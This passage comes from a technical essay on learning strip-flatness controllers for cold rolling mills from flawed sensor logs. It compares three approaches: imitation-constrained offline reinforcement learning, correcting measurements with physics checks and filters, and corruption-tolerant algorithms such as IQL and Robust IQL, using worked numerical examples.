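The controller doesn't receive f. It receives a noisy reading y and applies u = −ky. To estimate g from the log, someone could fit a straight line to the change in the reading against u. With fresh noise in each reading, the slope of that line is:

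estimated g = g + (1/k) × (noise's share of the reading's variance)

For example, if noise makes one reading 1 I-unit too high, the controller adjusts the actuator to lower the flatness. The next reading would be 1 I-unit lower on average even without the adjustment, because the error does not carry over, but the fitted line includes this fall in the adjustment's estimated effect.

With g = 0.5, k = 1 and a noise share of 20%, the estimate of g is 0.7, so the actuator looks 40% stronger than it is. A controller designed for 0.7 would apply 1.43 units of adjustment for each I-unit of error instead of the 2 needed, and would remove only 71% of the error in one step.

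Noise could make up 20% of the variance in the logged flatness even with a good roll. That would be the share if ABB's typical accuracy of 0.5 I-units were all random noise and the true flatness varied with a standard deviation of 1 I-unit. The better the old controller kept the strip flat, the less real variation the log contains and the larger the noise share.

Control engineers know this problem from *closed-loop identification*, estimating how a plant behaves while a controller runs it. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) finds a significant bias when engineers compare the plant's input and output directly. *Direct closed-loop identification of continuous-time systems using fixed-pole observer model* (2022) notes that the bias is often acceptable if the plant is stable and the noise is small compared with the signal. In the example above,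 a noise share of 2% would give an estimate of 0.52, and the error would hardly matter.

The standard remedy is to add a test signal unrelated to the noise. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a simulation that used such a signal, with noise making up about 10% of the output's variance. Methods designed for closed loops estimated the plant without bias, while an adapted open-loop method remained biased because its noise model was too simple. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also warns that direct methods can need a correct noise model. The paper's method predicts the output from the external signal, which can remove the bias for linear plants but only reduces it for nonlinear ones.

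A model that predicts the logged data well may still be wrong about the actuators. *Adaptive Control* proves, for one family of estimation methods, that the average squared prediction error stays bounded when disturbances are bounded, but this doesn't limit the error in the model's parameters in general. If the data don't vary enough, the parameter estimates can drift.

A Q-function takes both the reading and the adjustment as inputs, so learning it depends even more on variation in the old controller's actions. If the controller always applied −ky, each reading would occur with only one adjustment, and the learner could not compare different adjustments at the same reading. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) states that identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no outside signal. This problem is solved if operators sometimes add their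 own adjustments for reasons unrelated to the noise. Among records with the same reading, the noise is then the same on average for every adjustment, so comparing the adjustments gives the right value of g.

That comparison works only if the log contains the readings the controller received. Suppose a small random storage error has changed them, and the operators made no adjustments of their own. Among records with the same logged reading, the stronger corrections are then the ones where the controller received a larger flatness error, and a larger flatness error before a correction usually leaves a larger one after it. With the same values for g, k and the noise share, the estimate becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the actuator appears to push the wrong way. This is an extreme case, and independent variation in the adjustments would reduce the bias. But a storage error can mislead a learner in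 a way that an error at the roll does not, because the controller acted on the error at the roll.

In *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study how to judge a new policy in general from old records when an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and its result. They report that such factors make many existing methods ineffective. They solve this with an *instrumental variable*, which affects the action and influences the result only through that action. On a mill, small random test adjustments could serve as the instrumental variable.

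Noise has the opposite effect when the actions don't depend on it. Liu and He assigned treatments at random in their simulations, and the benefit of treatment rose by 1 for each unit of the true measurement. When noise made up 20% of the measurement's variance, Q-learning estimated the rise at about 0.8. Statisticians call this an *errors-in-variables* bias. Noise spreads out the measurements without spreading out the results, so the line fitted to them is flatter. The same share of noise adds 0.2 to the actuator's estimated strength in the mill example and subtracts 0.2 from the estimated rise here, although the two estimates measure different things. Correcting a mill's estimates as if noise always weakened an effect could therefore make them worse.

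The bias also affected decisions. With the smallest noise tested, rules learned from single noisy measurements chose both treatments correctly for 91.2% of new patients, compared with 96.1% for rules learned from corrected data. With the largest noise, the figures were 76.6% and 96.0%. These results assume that the new patients are measured accurately. When their measurements were as noisy as those used for learning, the correction did no better than averaging repeated measurements.

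### Why several Q-functions can agree on a wrong value

One way to check a learned value is to train several Q-functions, called an *ensemble*, and compare their estimates. The Q-functions usually start from different random settings and may train on different samples of the records. Where there are few records, their estimates tend to differ, and a cautious learner can avoid actions where they do. Researchers have proposed ensembles for flatness control.

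Each Q-function's estimate consists of three parts:

estimate = true value + shared error + individual error

Disagreement within the ensemble reflects only the errors that differ between its Q-functions. Suppose a masked sensor hides a buckle, so the log shows an average flatness error of 1 I-unit when the real error is 4. The true value is −400, but the log implies −100. Ten Q-functions might give estimates between −95 and −105. Choosing the lowest, as a cautious learner would, still leaves the value 295 too high. Averaging the estimates or training more Q-functions wouldn't help, because they all learn from the same false rewards. Training each one on a different sample of the log wouldn't help either, since every sample would contain about the same share of faulty records.

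Results from Liu and He show how misleading such agreement can be. They measured uncertainty by resampling each simulated data set 200 times and repeating the analysis on each sample, much as an ensemble does. The resulting ranges should have contained the true effect 95% of the time. With noise at 20% of the variance, they contained it 44.6% of the time for 500 patients and 2.8% of the time for 2,000. The bias was about the same size in both cases, but with more data the estimates clustered more closely around the wrong value.

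In the experiment by Yang, Zhong and colleagues, two leading ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, also lost much of their performance when 30% of the transitions contained random noise, particularly in the states or next states. The experiment doesn't show how much of this loss came from errors the Q-functions shared. In another method, using the lower of two estimates penalised corrupted data but could make learning unstable when the next states were wrong.

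Disagreement among the Q-functions can still reveal a fault that affects only a few records, because some Q-functions may fit those records more closely than others. If a roll has read 3 I-units high for months, the error is harder to detect, because every record contains the same offset and there are no accurate readings to make the Q-functions' estimates differ.

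## First view: learn from the records and stay close to past practice

The simplest response to faulty records is to train on them anyway and limit the damage by keeping the new policy close to what the old controller and its operators did. The researchers who developed this approach for flatness control were instead worried about the simplifications in simulators, and the abstract of their main paper does not mention sensor errors. But their objection to simulators is also the best argument for using records, even flawed ones.

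### A flatness controller trained in simulation

Deng and colleagues started with a simulator. Their 2022 controller builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the program tries out a policy, checks which actions earned more reward than expected and makes those actions more likely. PPO discourages updates that change an action's probability too much, typically by more than about 20% of its current value. If the policy chose an action 10% of the time and it turned out well, its probability would rise to roughly 12% before the program gathered new experience.

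The 2022 version runs several copies of the policy, called actors, in parallel, each starting from different random settings. It then updates them using only the experience of the actor that earned the highest reward. With ten actors, it would discard the experience from nine-tenths of the rolling, which matters little in a simulator but would be impractical on a mill. Choosing the best actor also requires accurate rewards, which a simulator can compute from the true flatness. On a mill, a sensor fault that hid a buckle could give a poor actor the highest reward, and the others would learn from its experience.

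In simulation, the controller outperformed conventional methods and leading reinforcement-learning methods on smoothness and on process capability, which is usually measured as the range a customer accepts divided by six standard deviations of the results. For example, a tolerance of ±10 I-units and a standard deviation of 2.5 would give 20/15, or 1.33. The paper's abstract ranks the methods but gives no figures for them.

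### Simulator errors and record errors

A policy trained in a simulator learns to control the simulator, which may respond differently from the mill. If one unit of adjustment changes the flatness by 0.5 I-units in the simulator but by 0.7 on the mill, the policy learns to apply 2 units for each I-unit of error. On the mill, this removes 140% of the error, so an edge that is 5 I-units too long becomes 2 I-units too short. The travel delay makes the overcorrection worse, as it did in the simulations by Song and colleagues. The learner also tends to find settings that work better in the simulator than on the mill, because those earn the highest simulated rewards. If the simulator ignored roll wear, for instance, frequent roll shifting would seem harmless.

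Because the records come from the real mill, they reflect roll heat, roll wear and hydraulic lag without anyone having to write equations for these effects. Keeping a simulator accurate would be a large job on a mill with as many rolling schedules as Ringwood's. Deng's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Setpoint Optimization and Control Method Design* (2024), presents offline learning as a way to avoid the biases of approximate models. But it still uses models to calculate machine settings, and it includes a paper on modelling strip rolling with a neural network.

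*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* offers some support for this view from the chemical industry. Offline learning outperformed model predictive control, which plans adjustments using a model of the plant. The researchers had built that model from the same operating data, so the result suggests that the modelling step can lose accuracy. It doesn't show how much faulty data would affect either controller.

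Varying a simulator's parameters during training can make it safer to use, because the policy has to work across a range of conditions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) credits this technique, *domain randomization*, with producing robust policies for a biological process. On a mill, it should reduce the harm from simulating the wrong actuator strength, though the policy may correct errors more cautiously than one trained with the right value.

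Errors in the records can also carry over into a simulator, because engineers use measurements to set its parameters. If they estimated the actuator strength from the log of a running controller, the simulator would have the closed-loop bias described earlier, unless they also made small test movements of the actuators.

I therefore expect a simulator to do better where a mill can run such tests and the physics is well understood, and records to do better where conditions vary too much to model. A simulator also provides the true flatness of the simulated strip, whereas a log contains only the readings. Engineers can add an offset of 3 I-units to the simulated roll's readings and see what the policy does to the steel.

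### An ensemble combined with imitation

The 2023 method of Deng and colleagues learns from data collected at a factory. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes it as TD3-BC with an ensemble of Q-functions. TD3-BC moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values but penalises it for departing from the recorded actions. The "BC" stands for *behaviour cloning*, which means training a policy to imitate. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) writes the goal as choosing the policy that maximises the average, over the records, of:

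Q(s, π(s)) − α(π(s) − a)²

Here a is the recorded action, π(s) is the action the policy would choose in the same state, and α sets the weight of imitation. The two terms can differ greatly in size. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, the squared difference is at most 4, while Q was about −400 in the earlier flatness example. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, therefore divides Q by its average absolute value.

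Suppose that in some state the average recorded bending adjustment was 0.2, while the Q-function peaks at 0.8 and falls with the square of the distance from that value. If the imitation term is as steep as the Q-function, the policy outputs 0.5. If it is three times as steep, the policy outputs 0.35.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) found that avoiding actions on which an ensemble of Q-functions disagrees was not enough to keep a learner near the data. In one test, the policy learned from an expert's control of a simulated hopping robot and favoured the actions on which four or ten Q-functions agreed most closely. The learned values were stable, but neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both did worse than a method that restricted the actions directly. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that even Q-functions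 trained on separate parts of a data set tend to be too similar, so they understate the uncertainty, apart from the errors they all share.

One weakness of imitation is that the squared penalty pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which may be one that nobody used. If half the operators respond to the same profile with an adjustment of +0.6 and half with −0.6, pure imitation gives zero. According to *Expert or not?* (2025), behaviour cloning can also perform poorly when the data mix expert behaviour with irrelevant behaviour. The Q-function helps because it can favour the better of the two adjustments and combine good stretches from different runs.

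Staying too close to a poor controller also prevents improvement. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) notes that methods with such strict limits do well on expert data but fail to find the best policy when the old one was poor. So α has to be large enough to stop overestimated values from misleading the policy, but small enough to let it improve on the records. An algorithm in Swazinna's doctoral thesis lets the user choose how close the policy stays to the one that produced the data. Mill operators could start close to past practice and loosen the limit as they gained confidence.

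Deng and colleagues report that their method outperformed the leading offline methods and produced the flattest strip. Their abstract doesn't give the flatness figures, the number of transitions or the names of the competing methods. The results also come from simulation, so the simulator's simplifications can affect the comparison even though they didn't affect the training.

A simulated test could also hide the effect of faulty records. Suppose the flatness roll read 3 I-units high while the mill was collecting data. The policy would learn to bring that reading to zero. In a simulator with an accurate roll, this produces flat strip and a good score, but on the mill, where the roll still reads high, it would leave the fibre 3 I-units too short. Estimating the policy's performance from the log wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the logged rewards contain the same offset.

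### Later learned controllers for rolling

Ensembles have remained popular in this field. *A novel deep ensemble reinforcement learning based control method for strip flatness* (Peng, Lei and colleagues, 2024) also applies them to cold rolling. Jie Sun co-authored this paper and both papers by Deng and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.

More recent work covers other parts of the mill. *Intelligent roll gap control based on deep reinforcement learning* (2026) trains a controller for the hydraulic system that sets the roll gap. It starts from a physical model and estimates the model's parameters from data, with a typical fitting error of about 0.0004 mm. In simulation, the controller kept the gap within −0.0034 to +0.0012 mm of its target. A close fit would not rule out a sensor offset, since the model could reproduce false readings just as closely. *Active control technology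 of strip mill vibration* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related learning method to control vibration.

At least one learned controller has run on a working mill. Wang and colleagues used it in hot rolling to correct the sideways drift of the strip's front end as it leaves the last rolls, which operators otherwise correct by hand. A model predicts the drift from the strip's dimensions, the rolling forces and past deviations, and a Q-learning controller then adjusts settings such as the difference in roll gap between the two sides. On a mill for strip up to about 2.25 m wide, the drift fell by about 30% on average across several steel grades. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but keeping the strip centred is a different task from controlling its flatness many times a second.

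Conventional flatness control has been improving too. *Analysis and optimization of flatness actuators model setting for tandem cold rolling* (2026) describes a model that accounts for how bending and tilting affect each other and for coolant spilling between zones. In a trial on a cold mill with five sets of rolls, the rate at which strip met the flatness target rose by about 8%. A learned controller would need to beat an up-to-date system like this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) argue that existing evaluations are often too narrow or inconsistent to show when learned controllers are suitable replacements for conventional ones.

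### Copying the old controller's mistakes

The imitation penalty discourages the policy from choosing untried actions, even when the Q-function rates them highly, but it does not protect the mill against actions that the old controller took often and for a bad reason.

Without a correction, for example, the old controller on Yu and colleagues' mill kept raising the bending force to remove false edge waves. A policy that imitates those records will raise the force too. The Q-function will also rate that action highly, because the logged flatness improved each time. Changing α would make little difference when both terms favour the same harmful action.

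A defender of this view could answer that the strip would be no worse than what the mill already produces. That is reasonable if the main concern is avoiding a dangerous new action, but less convincing if the mill is paying for a better controller, because the new policy would reproduce a defect that the mill's operators don't know about.

Copying past practice can help when operators have learned to correct for a faulty sensor. Suppose experienced operators know that the roll reads 3 I-units high, so they adjust the mill until the reading is 3 and the strip is flat. A learner that relied on the reward alone would treat the 3 as an error and drive the reading to zero. Imitation would keep the operators' correction, at least in part. But if someone later recalibrated the roll, the same habit would leave a real error of 3 I-units, so engineers need to know which habits in the log compensate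 for a faulty sensor.

The best reply in defence of imitation is that random errors in the reward or the next state cannot affect behaviour cloning, because it only fits actions to states. Behaviour cloning also does not bootstrap, so it does not carry errors back to earlier states.

Imitation also copes well with random noise at the roll. The log pairs each noisy reading with the action the old controller took in response, so imitation recovers the old rule, which was −ky in the earlier example. Storage errors cause a bias because the logged reading is no longer the one the controller used. If they make up 20% of the variance in the logged readings, imitation learns a response of 0.8k instead of k, and the new policy corrects flatness errors too weakly. This failure is much milder than the one in the estimate of actuator strength, which changed sign under the same storage error. The section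 on the third view covers benchmark measurements of imitation's resilience.

This reply applies fully only to pure imitation. TD3-BC also uses the Q-function, and its scaling step can amplify errors. Suppose a masked sensor makes every learned value −100 when it should be −400. If the error is the same for all actions, their ranking doesn't change. But the method divides Q by its average magnitude, which is now a quarter of what it should be, so the value term gets four times as much weight relative to imitation. A policy that would have moved 0.1 away from the recorded action could now move up to 0.4 away. A fault that makes the strip look flatter than it is can therefore weaken the constraint meant to keep the policy safe by holding it close to past practice.

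## Second view: correct the measurements before learning

Process-control engineers prefer to correct sensor readings before training. Many of the errors have known physical causes, and engineers already have equations for strip tension, roll bending and the spread of load between sensors. Correcting a reading once also corrects every state and reward computed from it, and the corrected records can be used with any learning method. Methods that correct data during training, the subject of the third view, must identify wrong values from the records alone.

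### Checks against physics and spare sensors

The simplest check compares readings that are physically related. The strip presses on the flatness roll with a total force of 2T sin(θ/2), where T is the tension and θ is the angle through which the strip turns. For a tension of 107 kN and an angle of 8°, this is about 15 kN. The forces measured in all the zones should add up to this total, so a mill that measures tension separately can compare the two. A check accurate to 1% would detect one dead sensor among 31, which lowers the sum by 3.2%, but would miss a sensor that has drifted 5% low, which lowers the sum by only 0.16%.

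When linked readings disagree slightly, engineers can use *data reconciliation*, which makes the smallest changes needed for the readings to be consistent, with the largest changes to the least accurate ones. Suppose the forces on the roll give a tension of 104 kN, with a standard error of 2 kN, and a separate meter reads 107 kN, with a standard error of 1 kN. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives 106.4 kN. A dead sensor would distort this result, so engineers first look for readings with large errors and leave them out.

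Spare sensors allow a finer check. On the roll in *automatic flatness control for cold rolling mills*, each zone contains four force sensors, which should agree when the strip is steady. If one reads 5% low, the zone appears about 2.7 I-units too long once per turn of the roll. This error becomes obvious after many turns, whereas a real defect shows up on all four sensors.

A hot strip centre or a misjudged strip edge also affects all four sensors, so detecting either requires evidence from outside the roll. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) argues generally that a correction needs evidence independent of the faulty channel. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that predicting faulty sensors from healthy ones requires redundant sensors.

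The old controller can also hide a fault. If the roll reads 3 I-units high, the controller still drives the reading to its target, so the logged error averages zero. The evidence is then in the actuator positions, which differ from those the strip should need. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) describes the same problem in buildings, where a control loop can mask the signs of a sensor fault or shift them elsewhere.

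The spread of load between sensors is probably the best case for correction, because engineers can measure it on a test bench. Yu and colleagues write the sensor readings as N = AF, where F is the list of real loads and A is a table of how strongly each load affects each sensor. They took A from the bench test described earlier, in which they loaded one zone at a time. The correction reverses the calculation:

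F = A⁻¹N

Suppose three zones each carry 100 N, and each sensor also picks up 15% of the load on each neighboring zone. The readings are 115, 130 and 115 N, and solving the three equations, one for each sensor, gives 100 N for each zone. The error changes with the distribution of the load, so subtracting a fixed amount from each reading would not work. Yu and colleagues report that their correction improved measurement and control in industrial use.

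The same correction could repair old logs. Flatness depends only on the ratio of each zone's force to the average force, and engineers can recover that ratio from the logged I-units if they also have the strip's tension, width and thickness.

### Rebuilding a dead zone

Replacing a dead sensor's reading with the average of its two neighbours works well when flatness changes smoothly across the strip. Suppose a strip with wavy edges has a flatness of 10x² I-units, where x runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. On a roll with 31 zones, the average is only 0.04 I-units too high. If the outermost zone fails, copying its one neighbour gives a value 1.3 I-units too low. Both errors are small compared with the false reading of 53 I-units from the dead sensor in the earlier example.

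The method fails if the defect is confined to the dead zone. Suppose that zone has a buckle of 12 I-units and its neighbours both read 1. The estimate is 1, so the buckle is missing from the record and the average error across the 31 zones is about 0.35 I-units too low. If the fault and the buckle both persisted, the learned value would be about 35 too high at a discount factor of 0.99.

The learner would also get no evidence that extra coolant on that zone removes the buckle. If some of the coolant spilled onto the neighbouring zones and made the strip there too short, the log would record only that harm.

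*Influence of work-roll grinding error and high-fidelity corrective grinding* (Patel, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes narrow defects like this as an ongoing problem for the metal industry and identifies small grinding errors in the work rolls as a primary cause.

The tension check could in principle recover the missing value by subtracting the forces in the 30 working zones from the total, but a 1% error in the measured tension would be larger than the buckle's effect on it. The hidden 11 I-units correspond to 22 N/mm², which is 20% of the zone's load but only 0.65% of the total. If only one of the zone's four sensors has failed, no estimate is needed, because the other three still measure the strip there. Otherwise, the log should mark the value as estimated so that a learner can ignore that zone when estimating the effect of coolant.

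### Filtering random noise

For random noise, the standard tool is a *Kalman filter*, which combines each reading with a prediction from a model of the plant. In every control cycle, it predicts the flatness from its last estimate and the latest adjustment, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose the prediction is 3 I-units with a standard deviation of 1, and the reading is 8 with a standard deviation of 2. Then K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate is 4. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that greater uncertainty about the process makes the filter rely more on the sensor, and greater sensor noise makes it rely less. If an engineer wrongly set the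 standard deviation of the noise to 0.5 I-units, K would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 7.

Control theory gives some support for cleaning the data first. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes the *separation principle*, under which engineers can design the filter and the controller independently. Combining the best filter with the best controller gives the best overall system if the plant is linear, the noise is normally distributed, the penalty is quadratic and the filter's model is correct. A learned policy on a real mill has no such guarantee, but researchers still combine filtering with reinforcement learning. For example, *State-augmented deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around an elliptical cylinder* (2026) includes Kalman-filtered measurements in the learner's state.

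The main objection is that the filter needs a correct model of the plant and the noise. Suppose engineers estimated the actuator strength as 0.7 from the log of a running controller, when the true value is 0.5. From a flatness of 5 I-units, an adjustment of −2 units brings the strip to 4, but the filter predicts 3.6. With K = 0.2 and an accurate reading, it records 3.68. Estimating the actuator strength from the cleaned log would then give 0.66, which seems to confirm the wrong model.

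Engineers can test a filter by checking that the differences between its predictions and the readings average zero and show no pattern. This check would reveal many wrong settings, but not a constant offset. If the readings are always 3 I-units too high, the estimates rise until they are also 3 I-units too high, and the differences then average zero. Engineers still need a known test load or a separate measurement of the strip to find the offset.

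With a complete log, engineers can also use later readings to improve earlier estimates. This works for calculating the reward, which the controller doesn't need during operation. The state should still depend only on readings available at the time, to avoid the problem that interpolated gaps cause.

### Estimating the reward

Dogru's thesis filters the reward directly, treating the recorded reward as a noisy measurement of a true reward that changes slowly from one step to the next. A Kalman filter is poorly suited to this because it assumes symmetric noise. A reward equal to minus the size of an error can't be higher than zero, so when the true reward is close to zero, noise mostly lowers the recorded reward.

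Dogru therefore used a *particle filter*, which represents the unknown reward by many guesses, here 500. At each step, the filter shifts every guess at random but keeps it at or below zero. It then gives more weight to the guesses that best fit the recorded reward, draws a new set that favours them, and takes the average as its estimate.

The test used a pilot-scale vessel in which oil floats on water, modelled on equipment from the oil sands industry. The learner had to find the boundary between the liquids in camera images by moving a small box up or down one pixel at a time. Its reward was minus the distance between the centre of the box and the level measured by pressure sensors. Dogru trained it on 80 images taken one second apart, with and without added noise in the reward.

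The particle filter's mean squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for a Kalman filter and 0.011 for a moving average. Another set of figures in the thesis shows a tenfold advantage over the Kalman filter, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The particle filter also ignored ten artificial outliers, but these were positive rewards, which are impossible. A false reading within the normal range would be harder to filter out.

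Noise delayed learning considerably and made it unstable, and the filter largely prevented this. The differences in the final test were much smaller:

| Training | Average tracking error |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 5.318% |
| Added noise, no filter | 5.469% |
| Added noise, particle filter | 5.376% |

The filter recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to noise, but the loss was only 0.15 percentage points. Dogru also chose the filter's noise settings to give the lowest error, which requires knowing the true reward, which is unavailable in a mill. The experiment also leaves out the problems that arise when past actions depended on the noise, because moving a box on an image does not change the liquid, whereas a flatness controller changes the strip.

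A later chapter extends the Kalman filter to lopsided noise by adding parameters for the asymmetry. In Dogru's tests on reward data with three kinds of artificial noise, the new filter's mean squared error was 35% to 49% lower than an ordinary Kalman filter's. When a conventional controller used the new filter to regulate the liquid level in a real tank, the squared control error fell by only 3% to 7%. A large reduction in estimation error may therefore improve control only slightly.

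The noise in these tests averaged zero, and Dogru notes that biased noise may need a separate correction. The thesis recommends servicing a level sensor if dust has built up on it. *K-Score* (2026) also applies a Kalman filter to rewards, but to rescale them during training, not to correct faulty sensors.

### Losing real events

A filter can also remove real changes in flatness. With K fixed at 0.2, a real jump of 5 I-units that lasted two control cycles would peak at 1.8 I-units in the cleaned record. Deleting outliers has a similar drawback. If the errors are normally distributed, a rule that rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the prediction discards 0.27% of good readings, or about 6,000 per hour on a 31-zone roll. It would also discard many sudden defects, which are rare in the log and are what the controller most needs to learn about.

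*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the same trade-off in particle physics, where undetected detector faults can invalidate an entire analysis, but overly cautious flagging throws away good data.

The best reply is that engineers can judge a reading by more than its size. A jump on all four sensors in a zone is probably real, even if the model didn't predict it. Engineers can also keep the raw reading beside the cleaned one and record the reason for each change, so they can undo a mistaken correction.

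Fault detection also has limits. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a study of faulty robot thrusters, calls explicit fault detection brittle because each type of fault needs its own signature and combinations of faults quickly become unmanageable. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) credits the classical methods with certified responses, but these cover only faults that engineers anticipated.

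Small faults may also escape detection. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) describes a model that cleans data from heating and cooling systems and detects faults. The model could reliably detect a deteriorating sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0 °C, because it tolerated smaller amounts so well.

### Cleaned states and recorded actions

Correcting the readings creates a mismatch with the recorded actions, because the old controller responded to the uncorrected values. Suppose it increased the bending force in response to the false edge waves that Yu and colleagues calculated. In the corrected log, the controller would appear to increase the force when the strip was already flat. A policy that imitated this log would learn to do the same, even with perfect readings.

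Correcting the measurements helps a learner that relies on the Q-function, because the corrected transitions would show that the extra bending actually causes a centre buckle and a lower reward.

The old controller's response to random noise can even help engineers measure actuator strength. Among records with the same true flatness, its adjustments differed only because the noise differed, so they act like the random test movements that engineers use for this measurement. In the earlier example, where the uncorrected log gave a strength of 0.7, comparing these records would give the true value of 0.5. The comparison requires accurate corrections, and a badly tuned filter would bring back part of the bias.

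A mill should therefore keep both the raw readings, which the controller responded to, and the corrected ones, which show what the strip did. Engineers who know the old control rule can apply it to the corrected readings and train the policy to imitate the resulting adjustments. They can't do this for operators' manual adjustments, which followed no written rule. They should leave the recorded adjustment in the transition, because it is the one that changed the steel.

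*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a field test of home heating and cooling. The learner received the temperature of the air returning to the system, but the thermostat switched the equipment according to its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the system early, so the house used less energy than the policy predicted and the learner trained on biased transitions. The researchers had accepted this risk to get more detailed data.

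On a mill, the new policy needs live readings corrected in the same way as its training data. If engineers trained it on corrected profiles but then fed it uncorrected readings from the roll, it would respond to false edge waves by adding bending force to flat strip.

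## Third view: use learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted records

Cleaning a log removes the errors that engineers know how to look for. It leaves others, such as the effect of a temperature difference nobody measured, or a false reading within the normal range. Machine-learning researchers try to make the learning algorithm less sensitive to these remaining errors. Their methods don't need equations for the mill. Most rely instead on wrong records being a minority that fits badly with the rest of the data, so a program can reduce their influence without knowing what caused them.

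### How Implicit Q-Learning works

Much of this research starts from Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021. It learns a Q-function, a policy, and a separate function V(s) for the value of a state. The Q-function minimises the average of:

[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]²

Many other methods replace V(s′) with the estimated value of the new policy's next action, which may be an action that nobody has tried on the mill. IQL avoids this by learning V only from recorded actions. A plain average of their Q-values would describe past practice, so IQL uses an *expectile*, an average that gives more weight to the higher values. With x = Q(s, a) − V(s), it minimises the average of:

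τx² when x is positive, and (1 − τ)x² when x is negative

Suppose two bending adjustments appear equally often in the log for the same state, with Q-values of −400 and −500. Their average is −450, but with τ = 0.7 the expectile is −430. As τ approaches 1, V approaches −400, the Q-value of the better adjustment.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, but each one counts according to how much better it was than V:

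weight = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

In the example, the differences are +30 and −70. If the program divides them by 100 to keep the exponents manageable and uses β = 3, the weights are about 2.5 and 0.12, so the better adjustment counts 20 times as much as the other. In the earlier example, where some operators chose +0.6 and others −0.6, these weights would give a weighted average of about +0.54 instead of zero.

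A wrong Q-value can therefore change the weight a record gets, but it can't move the policy towards an action far from any in the log. Yang, Zhong and colleagues checked whether this explains IQL's resilience by replacing the weighted imitation with updates that move the policy towards higher Q-values. On corrupted data, the scores fell almost to zero. Removing the expectile step lowered them less.

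But if a masked sensor hides a defect and raises a record's advantage over V by 1 on the scale above, the exponential weights make that record count 20 times as much. Unless the program caps the weights, IQL may mostly imitate the stretches of rolling in which the roll failed to detect a buckle.

### Which algorithms failed

The 2023 experiment by Yang, Zhong and colleagues set the standard test for this line of work. It uses public data from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, recorded while another program was still learning to control them. The researchers added random noise to 30% of the transitions, disturbing one element at a time by up to one standard deviation in either direction. Small errors in the rewards did little damage, so they replaced the rewards in the corrupted transitions with random numbers between −30 and 30. They then tested each learned policy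 on a robot with accurate readings. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

On average, the two ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, lost 69% and 62% of their scores. CQL, which lowers the learned values of untried actions, lost 42%, and IQL lost 31%. The losses varied widely by type of error. On Hopper, EDAC scored 101 when only the actions were noisy, better than any other method, but about 1 when the states or next states were noisy. IQL did fairly well with noisy rewards and actions but also scored about 1 on Hopper with noisy next states.

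Plain imitation is less robust than its 0.4% loss suggests. It ignores rewards and next states, so half of the tests could not affect it. With noisy states, its average score fell by about 10%, and its Walker2d score fell by 40%. It happened to do better with noisy actions, which offset most of that loss. When the researchers chose the action errors to do as much harm as possible, its score halved. Its scores were also low to begin with, and it averaged 23.7 with corrupted data, compared with 43.6 for IQL.

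Weighted imitation is not enough on its own to handle noisy states. SQL also learns this way, but it averaged only 3.3 with noisy states, compared with 33.5 for IQL.

### The three changes in Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues changed IQL in three ways to make Robust IQL (RIQL). The simplest is *observation normalisation*, which subtracts each state variable's average and divides by its standard deviation so that variables with large values don't dominate. On a mill, for example, roll shifting covers hundreds of millimetres while flatness errors are a few I-units. Earlier research had found little benefit from normalisation on clean data, but it helped IQL under most kinds of corruption.

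Faulty readings can distort the normalisation. Suppose the flatness in one zone normally has a standard deviation of 2 I-units, and a dead sensor adds 53 I-units to 1% of the readings. The standard deviation rises to about 5.6, so after normalisation the real differences in that zone are about a third as large as they should be.

The second change replaces the squared error in the Q-function's training with the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones:

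x²/(2δ) if the size of x is at most δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Suppose an action has ten records, nine with a target value of −400 and one with −740 because of a dead sensor. The squared error is smallest at the average, −434. With δ = 1, the Huber loss is smallest at about −400.1, so the faulty record has almost no effect. If six of the ten records were faulty, however, the Huber estimate would be about −739, close to the faulty value.

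A bigger objection is that an extreme target can be real. If an action really did lead to a state worth much less one time in ten, its correct value would be −434, because the Bellman equation averages over outcomes. The Huber loss would still give −400.1 and make the action look safer than it is. The proof that this loss recovers the right values assumes that the errors average zero, which isn't true of a dead sensor. Mill engineers could exempt real events such as strip breaks from the Huber loss, but they would have to identify them first.

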